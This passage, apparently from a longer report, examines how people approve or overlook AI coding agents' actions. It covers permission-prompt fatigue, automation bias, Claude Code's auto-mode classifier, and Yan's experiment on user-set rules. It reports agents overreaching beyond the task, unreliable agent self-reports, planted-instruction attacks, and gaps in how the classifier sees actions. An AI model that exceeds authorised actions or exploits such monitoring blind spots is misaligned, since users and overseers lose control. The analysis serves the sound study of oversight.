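Participants in these experiments had been told to check the agent's work, but on the job, reading a prompt competes with finishing the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. Some said they look only at particular details, with about 32% checking which file the request names and 25% concentrating on the command or title. In the invoice example, a user could make both checks and still send the rows.

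Respondents were much firmer about certain kinds of access:

- 62% would never let an agent have sensitive data.
- 59% would never grant access to email or other personal information.
- 56% would never grant administrator rights.
- 23% would never allow a deletion, and 69% were less likely to allow one than other actions.

By contrast, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent would only read. Reading carries a risk even though it changes nothing, because an agent has to read a secret before it can leak it. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 17% involved leaked secrets. Most respondents would presumably refuse to let an agent read a folder if they knew it contained passwords, but the request may not mention them.

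The other limits also depend on what the prompt shows. A user who means to refuse every deletion will probably reject "rm", the usual command for deleting files. She may still approve a Python program that deletes them, because the prompt shows only the program's name. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

In the survey, 73% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, yet 63% said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 people, more than a third of the sample, must have reported both.

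That combination can be consistent, because someone who understands agents well may know that agents' reports are often unreliable, as Zhong and colleagues' findings suggest. But the interviews point to a less flattering explanation. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, and several felt confident only about what they could see, such as changed files and output. That may be enough to judge a deletion in a visible folder, but not the build script that reads a key in the background.

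The figures are self-reported, and people tend to overrate both their care and their understanding. The respondents were volunteers who work with software professionally, many of them recruited through professional contacts and online forums. The pump designer would probably understand less of the same prompts than they did.

About 42% of respondents sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, while 46% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the resources to supervise agents. A short list of the files an agent has opened would be one such resource, but only the company that builds the harness can provide it.

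### Wording, buttons and defaults

Users can respond differently to two prompts that give the same facts. The clearest measurements come from cookie notices, which are websites' requests for consent to tracking. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website.

Some notices had only an "Accept" button. Among people using phones or tablets, 50.8% clicked it when it was highlighted in a contrasting colour, compared with 39.2% when it was plain text. Design made a far larger difference in notices with a tick box for each purpose or company. About 30% of mobile visitors accepted everything when all the boxes were ticked in advance, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes started empty. The two groups can hardly have differed that much in their wishes about tracking, so most of the acceptances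 must reflect the default.

Position also mattered, as about 37% of visitors responded to a notice at the bottom left of the screen, compared with 3% for a bar at the top. Wording had much less influence. Visitors answered slightly differently when the notice mentioned "cookies" instead of "your data", and a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to agents. Most visitors to the website left within ten seconds, and they could ignore the notice. An approval request interrupts a task the user wants done, and the task usually waits until she answers. Wording can still matter for agents, because Utz and colleagues changed only a couple of words about the same practice, whereas the text of an approval request can reveal or omit the one fact that would change the user's mind.

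Visitors' beliefs about refusing may be more relevant. Of 94 people who answered a follow-up question, 28 thought that declining cookies would keep them out of the website. A user may similarly suspect that answering "no" will end her task. She might be more willing to refuse if Claude Code's prompts made clear that the agent continues when she adds a comment to her "no".

Experiments of this kind on agents' approval prompts are hard to find. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) warns that AI could adapt consent dialogs to each person by highlighting "Agree", playing down "Decline" and choosing words based on the user's past behavior, but it does not measure this. Some harnesses already let the model describe its own request, so a persuasive description could appear even if no designer intended it. For example, a model that calls the deletion of "old_exports" a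 "routine cleanup" makes approval more likely without saying anything plainly false.

A company can remove some of this influence without waiting for experiments. It can give "yes" and "no" the same prominence, and make the user choose "don't ask again" separately from the approval. It can also leave every answer unselected when the prompt appears, so someone who presses Enter without looking approves nothing.

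## What repeated requests do to attention

Each participant in Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens judged twelve requests, but a programmer who uses an agent at work may face hundreds in one session, according to Zhong and colleagues. A clear prompt does little for people who have stopped reading prompts, and their approval is weaker as consent.

### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. The employee probably reads her first permission prompt. The next twenty have the same box and buttons, and nothing bad happens when she approves them. After a while, perhaps without ever deciding to stop reading, she recognises the box by its shape and presses the key before she has taken in the command.

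Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at security warnings over five working days. Their attention declined as the warnings repeated and recovered at least partly between days.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An employee with this bias may read a command, find it odd and approve it anyway because she assumes the agent has a reason. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. This is nearly always the order of events with approval requests, because the user first learns of a step when the agent proposes it.

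A more striking prompt might get a habituated user to pay attention again, but it wouldn't help one who trusts the agent more than her own doubts, and it would do little for one who is in a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver work, in which case the user may already know that she isn't checking.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they had to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms worked. This involved four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. The researchers had the agent argue for one option, picked at random, without telling the analysts. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about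 50% if the agent had no influence.

Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Yet 52% of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

The trial shows that agents influence experts, but not that they lead them into error. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that every option was defensible, and that a person who follows a sound argument may still be thinking independently. It also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro that come closer to testing for automation bias, because the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say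 they didn't know. With the suggestions, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

### Dialogs and warnings before agents

In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. More than half answered in under eight seconds, too fast to have read the text. People accepted more often when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, and less often when its wording was polite or its buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell suspected that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. If so, users may click through even an agent's first prompt out of habit.

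In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied whether people paid attention to and understood the list of everything an app could access, which Android then showed before installation. In both an online survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant, so many of those who looked must have misunderstood at least part of what they saw. The study didn't vary how often people had seen such lists, so it can't show that repetition caused the inattention.

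Users heeded other warnings much more often. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, covered more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser couldn't verify a secure connection, they continued past about a third of the warnings in Firefox but 70% in Chrome. Differences between the two browsers' users may explain some of that gap, but Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can strongly affect behaviour, and that experts were wrong to dismiss warnings as useless.

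Browser warnings about malicious websites are rare for most people and usually give them a good reason to turn back, which probably helped make the best of these warnings effective. An agent's permission prompts, by contrast, appear all day and mostly concern harmless commands.

### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93% in March. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

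The high approval rate is poor evidence that many Claude Code users click reflexively, though they may well do so. Anthropic argues that the rate suggests this, while accepting that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands would approve 99.9%, more than Claude Code's users do. The table compares this reviewer with three others who see the same 1,000 commands.

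| Reviewer | Commands refused | Approval rate | Chance of stopping the dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only what is dangerous | 1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 30 commands at random | 30 | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses the dangerous command and 29 she doesn't want | 30 | 97% | 100% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, though one is useless as a safeguard and the other is excellent. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the model may have proposed fewer commands that should have been rejected.

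Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command. Some of them may be working on a disposable machine where little can go wrong. But even a user who would have read the prompts carefully isn't reviewing those commands once she has turned the prompts off.

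### One dangerous command in a long session

To test whether people notice danger in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

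The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Requiring the tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so those commands weren't easy for people to recognise either.

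With this many testers, chance alone is very unlikely to have produced such a low figure. The more serious doubts are about what the experiment represents. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default on most of its plans. The announcement also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how clear the danger was.

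The testers weren't working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A paid tester who wants to finish may approve a deletion that she would never allow in her own project. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and the testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people before and after they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before that command. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers, and the decline would partly reflect who was still answering. Habituation is still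 the most natural explanation because it would produce this pattern.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report one for either side of this experiment. In its March tests, however, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, which Anthropic treats as harmless, so its 89% catch rate probably didn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

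Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own mode, perhaps because of the kind of work they were doing, and a model graded the harm.

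### Evidence from outside the company

An independent replication of the experiment is hard to find. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, responded the day after the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant requests to click "OK" won't make people safe, but notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asks for independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claim that its classifier had withstood every attack through planted instructions.

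In the closest outside comparison, a study by Hossain and colleagues, participants using the conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, about three times the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But they only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and had no reason to expect danger. Everyday work is more like Anthropic's experiment, and dangerous commands come up less than once per session. So 13.6% is a plausible catch rate for a busy programmer, but it isn't a fixed limit on what people can notice.

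Many programmers also report approving agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they did this for seven types of action, such as running destructive commands. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

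Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review may not catch a bad command, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers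 did.

These answers show what people believe about their habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The survey also doesn't show that repeated prompts caused the habits. But it does make ignorance of the danger a less likely explanation for careless approvals, so more training on the risks of agents may achieve little if the prompts stay the same.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

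Mitchell and colleagues treat inattention as part of a larger process, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice and slowly loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes. She is then poorly prepared to deal with a rare and serious failure when it happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

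Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they don't claim to have observed. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its model on them, the model could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less likely to check.

They claim that attention wears down within a session and that years of use cause a lasting loss of skill, but the evidence for the two claims is unequal. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the first claim. For the second, they rely largely on programmers' accounts of their own experience and on research into other uses of automation and AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Someone would have to follow the same users over months to learn whether approving an agent's actions has a similar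 effect.

The plan-rejection figure fits poorly with the strongest version of their view, that supervising an agent broadly destroys people's judgement. People turn down plans thirteen times as often as commands. If their judgement were gone, they would presumably approve plans without much thought too. Many evidently can still disagree with an agent when they care about the question and can understand it.

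The figure doesn't support much more than that. A plan is more likely to need changes than a command is to be dangerous, so even a perfectly alert user would reject plans more often. Plans also give users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval methods, counts abstract plans among the most informative things agents show their users and the raw one-line command among the least. A user who rejects a plan may also just want something different, so the rejection doesn't show that she would notice an unsafe plan. Anthropic's analysts mostly went along with the agent on questions of method, which are more like plans than like shell commands.

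Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often partway through a plan.

Usage data partly support the objection. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be sensible for work that can be undone, but it is a bad way to supervise a deletion,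 which may finish before anyone interrupts.

### Remedies and what researchers have measured

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for the companies that build agents and for the organisations that use them:

- Builders can make users think at important moments, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- They can save the user's attention for decisions that need it, and let her review related actions together.
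- Organisations can watch for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- They can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI.
- They can choose reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from a yes.

Mitchell and colleagues offer these as proposals and haven't tested them together. The last one doesn't work well for a user with her own agent. The employee who wants her folder tidied always gains by approving, because the job gets finished. Her firm could separate the roles by sending a few serious actions to a colleague for approval, but it could hardly do that for every command.

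The most obvious remedy is to send fewer requests, and Anthropic's figures suggest how much this might help. In the earlier example, one action in a hundred was wrong and each prompt took 15 seconds. At a catch rate of 17%, asking saves time if a mistake takes more than about 147 minutes to repair. At 5%, that threshold rises to 500 minutes. If repetition causes the decline, a needless prompt wastes the seconds it takes to answer and also makes later prompts less useful.

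This calculation comes from one experiment, though, and no published study seems to have randomly assigned some users fewer prompts than others and compared what they caught. The way prompts are reduced also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do.

Only indirect evidence supports grouping requests. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with one large decision than with many small ones, but the two kinds of decision differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes to a file line by line, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may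 both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely. Large groups can also be hard to review, since 55% of the developers had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or spread over many files. Grouping also works only if the agent can delay its actions until the review or undo them afterwards.

Researchers have tested added friction more directly, although not on agents' permission prompts. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice in several forms. Some designs forced people to think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses its prompts by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the most effective ones.

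Vance and colleagues tested a gentler change, varying the appearance of permission warnings, in a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Users heeded the warnings less and less as the weeks passed, but the decline was considerably slower for those who saw the varied versions. This is good evidence that variety counters habituation. It probably does nothing about automation bias, because a user who trusts the agent will trust it whatever the request looks like.

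Friction can also defeat its own purpose. If the employee had to type a reason at every prompt, she would soon look for the setting that turns prompts off, as many Claude Code users already have. The extra effort makes more sense for the few actions that could do lasting damage, provided the software can identify them.

A firm that relies on its employees' approvals could test whether they review requests carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss one a break or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was a large-scale test of this kind, and it showed that such a test can be harmless, because only the text of the prompt has to change. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge people's performance. An employee who fears that would have a reason to refuse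 commands she should approve.

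## Rules set in advance and approval by a second model

A firm can have its agents ask employees fewer questions instead of testing the employees' attention. One way is for an employee to set standing rules, each of which allows all actions of a certain kind, refuses them, or sends them to her for a decision. The other is automated approval, in which a second model decides for her whether an action may run. An employee who sets a rule makes the decision herself but before she has seen the action, while the second model evaluates the actual action but has to infer what she would want.

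### Research proposals and commercial agents

Many systems apply one security policy to all their users. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) argue that no single policy suits everyone. For example, a policy might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would frustrate a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, and it wouldn't protect one who never wants to share those details. They therefore surveyed 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, that let permissions differ from user to user.

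For each system, they examined how the user states a rule, how the software turns it into a form it can apply, and how the software enforces the result. A user might write "don't share my medical details" and leave a language model to interpret the sentence, or might pick "always", "once" or "never" from a list and have ordinary code enforce the choice.

Twelve of the proposals are designed to save the user effort. Eleven use formal methods, which give each rule an exact meaning, and twelve enforce rules deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same result. No proposal does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn from users' answers but give them no way to undo what was learned. This is a serious gap, because a user who can't withdraw a permission has less control over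 it than a patient has over a course of treatment.

Commercial agents do better on withdrawal. But when Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026, they found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and letting a model make decisions they could hardly see or influence. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all, and the agent opened Gmail freely. Codex had an optional automated review, but users could turn it on only for all tools at once.

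The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". The browser's records showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't choose to be asked every time. The label was misleading, although a draft is harmless and easy to delete. Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

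### Yan's experiment

In August 2026, Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The participants were 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, mostly to do with a trip. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant wanted to:

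- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 travel insurance
- buy a $25 airport lounge pass
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- read private messages
- post publicly that the user was travelling.

One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and sending ten to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

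| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Users' own rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the order of the actions and the differences between them, Yan estimated that the group that set its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (95% CI 3.2 to 25.8).

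Participants' rules allowed few of the overreach actions that ran; participants approved most of them when prompted. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of those, bringing the number that ran to 148.

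People who had set rules approved each of the seven actions more often than people in the other groups. For example, 74% of those asked let the assistant read private messages, compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 74% excludes anyone who had chosen "never" for private information and so saw no prompt about it. But the gap remains in the overall blocking rates, which include the "never" rules. If the rule-setters had refused prompts as often as the group asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did.

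Yan's data don't show why the group with rules approved so much. Its members may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. The number of prompts is unlikely to be the reason, because the automated-review group saw about as many and approved fewer. However, that group knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so its members may have taken each prompt as a warning.

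The result for automated review reflects people's decisions more than the model's. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, and participants then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the task required, including the ride to the airport.

### What choosing "ask" leaves open

A user may welcome an action outside the assigned task. In the group that approved everything, 88% of people allowed the call to the airport, and many of them may have been glad of it. Yan therefore treats whether the task authorised an action and whether the person wanted it as separate questions. A user can give real permission for something she didn't request, so the low blocking rate doesn't show that these approvals were invalid.

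But some of these approvals seem inconsistent with what people had said earlier. Before the task began, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant said the assistant should never take such an action on its own but later received a prompt about one. Participants approved 24 of those prompts. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking.

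"Ask" was a reasonable choice for such broad categories. The rule for deletions covered both a duplicate itinerary, which the task required the assistant to delete, and the old timesheet. The assistant would have deleted the timesheet under "allow" and couldn't have deleted the duplicate under "never". 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information. "Never" would have blocked two overreach actions there and no useful ones, but people couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

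Yan suggests that software help people write narrower rules. For instance, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow future messages to that person while still asking about everyone else. The user would have to confirm the new rule, so earlier approvals wouldn't become a permission without the user's knowledge. Another suggestion is a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel it. Since silence isn't consent, a countdown could be justified only if the action is harmless.

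The experiment has several weaknesses:

- Nobody's own money or data was at stake.
- Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later recruited more people only for the group with its own rules, to bring it closer to the others in size. The gaps were at least as large among the 94 people recruited earlier, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.
- In a stricter analysis that corrected for making several comparisons, the gap with approval of every action remained statistically reliable. The gap with automated review did not.
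- The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show that writing rules makes people approve more.

The time saved is also uncertain. Setting rules saved about 13 seconds in total compared with approving everything, but the interval runs from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving could grow over weeks of use, since people set the rules only once. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups, so a company couldn't detect the weaker protection by asking users whether they feel in control.

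A rule such as "never delete anything" also needs software that identifies which tools delete things. Yan classified the tools by hand for the experiment, but separately built a classifier that sorts tools by their descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. A user who chose "never" could reasonably have expected it to stop every prohibited tool.

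### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines standing rules with review by a second model. The user's rules apply first, with some exceptions. Most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder then run without review. Most other actions, chiefly shell commands and network operations, go to the second model, a classifier. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, the classifier reviews the action again with written reasoning. On Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of actions, and the second review cut this to 0.4%.

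The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's arguments from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and keeps out instructions planted in web pages. But the classifier can have less information than the agent. If the agent lists the contents of "old_exports" and finds drawings that a colleague saved that morning, the list doesn't reach the classifier. Anthropic partly makes up for this by checking the project's version history before some destructive commands and reporting unsaved changes to the classifier, but that wouldn't help in a folder of drawings without a version history.

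By default, Anthropic has the classifier block, among other things:

- permanent destruction of files that existed before the session
- code that the agent downloads and runs straight away
- mass deletion in cloud storage
- changes to systems that customers are using
- messages that contain sensitive details the user hasn't authorised for that recipient.

The user can lift many of these blocks by asking specifically for the action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Similarly, the employee's request to tidy her folder shouldn't authorise permanently deleting "old_exports", but "delete old_exports" should. This is close to O'Neill's view that consent covers an act only as described. Anthropic also limits such an approval to one action unless the user makes clear that it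 covers later ones too.

The classifier keeps some blocks in place whatever the user says. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so to do that she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the reason and tries another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and it also asks whenever one of the user's own "ask" rules requires it. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the user gets fewer requests for input as well as for approval.

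A user can tell the agent in conversation not to publish anything until she has reviewed it, and the classifier will block attempts to publish. But Anthropic warns that the classifier can lose this instruction when the software compresses a long session. Summer Yue believes that compression caused her agent to lose her instruction to wait for her approval. A deny rule still applies after a session is compressed.

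Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what a user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission for a force push, or treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

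### Broad rules and harm in real sessions

Yan's participants mostly chose to be asked, but programmers who use Claude Code often write rules that stop the questions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule by hand that allows some shell commands. It adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. The company doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all active users with such a broad rule was either about a quarter or about half.

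This doesn't show that programmers are more reckless than Yan's participants, because manual mode already asks about most commands and people mainly write rules to stop the questions. But a user who stops prompts about one harmless script by allowing all Python programs also allows any later script that deletes her folder. Auto mode suspends these broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier, but keeps narrower rules, such as one for running tests.

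Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Rules set in advance also make this comparison harder to interpret, because users in some of the manual sessions may have used them to allow most commands and approved very few individually.

Both percentages also leave out sessions that the monitoring didn't flag and sessions from accounts that don't allow Anthropic to use their data for training and analysis. If there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the monitoring flagged 100 in manual mode and 260 in auto mode, the reported rates would mean about six seriously harmful sessions in each, and auto mode would have been no safer. Without knowing how many sessions were flagged in each mode, readers can't tell how often harm occurred overall.

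A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious from 7 upwards, with 7 given for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and says the gap held at every level of severity it tested. A click on a prompt didn't count as an explicit request, so the 6.3% may include actions that users approved. Not counting clicks seems right if users clicked without reading, but it means the comparison doesn't measure how often an agent acted without approval.

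Tests by outside companies give a little more evidence. Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without any permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models, and the test is a poor measure of what the classifier added.

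Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. It defends auto mode by arguing that most people don't review that carefully, as its test with 1,053 paid testers suggested.

### When a company changes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users had to turn on. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, as Hall confirmed in *PSA* (2026). According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. In an update of 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default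 the following week in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, sees an important difference between offering auto mode as an option and making it the default. He had switched it on in June, knowing what it did, and accepted that any bad result would be his own fault, but a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

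It is hard to say that those people consented. Users who had chosen another mode generally kept it, and many were asked whether to switch. Users who had never chosen one got only a notice with a link, shown once at the top of a terminal session. Someone who missed it hasn't agreed to anything. Continuing to use the product is also weak evidence of consent, because pre-ticked boxes strongly raised acceptance of tracking on the German shopping website.

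But most users never consented to Manual mode either. Software has to start in some mode, and if Anthropic believes its classifier protects people better than prompts they don't read, it could reasonably object to leaving them with those prompts. Users can return to Manual mode with one keystroke. On Miller and Wertheimer's view, the change could be fair to users who hadn't studied it, as long as the company described it honestly and didn't leave them worse off.

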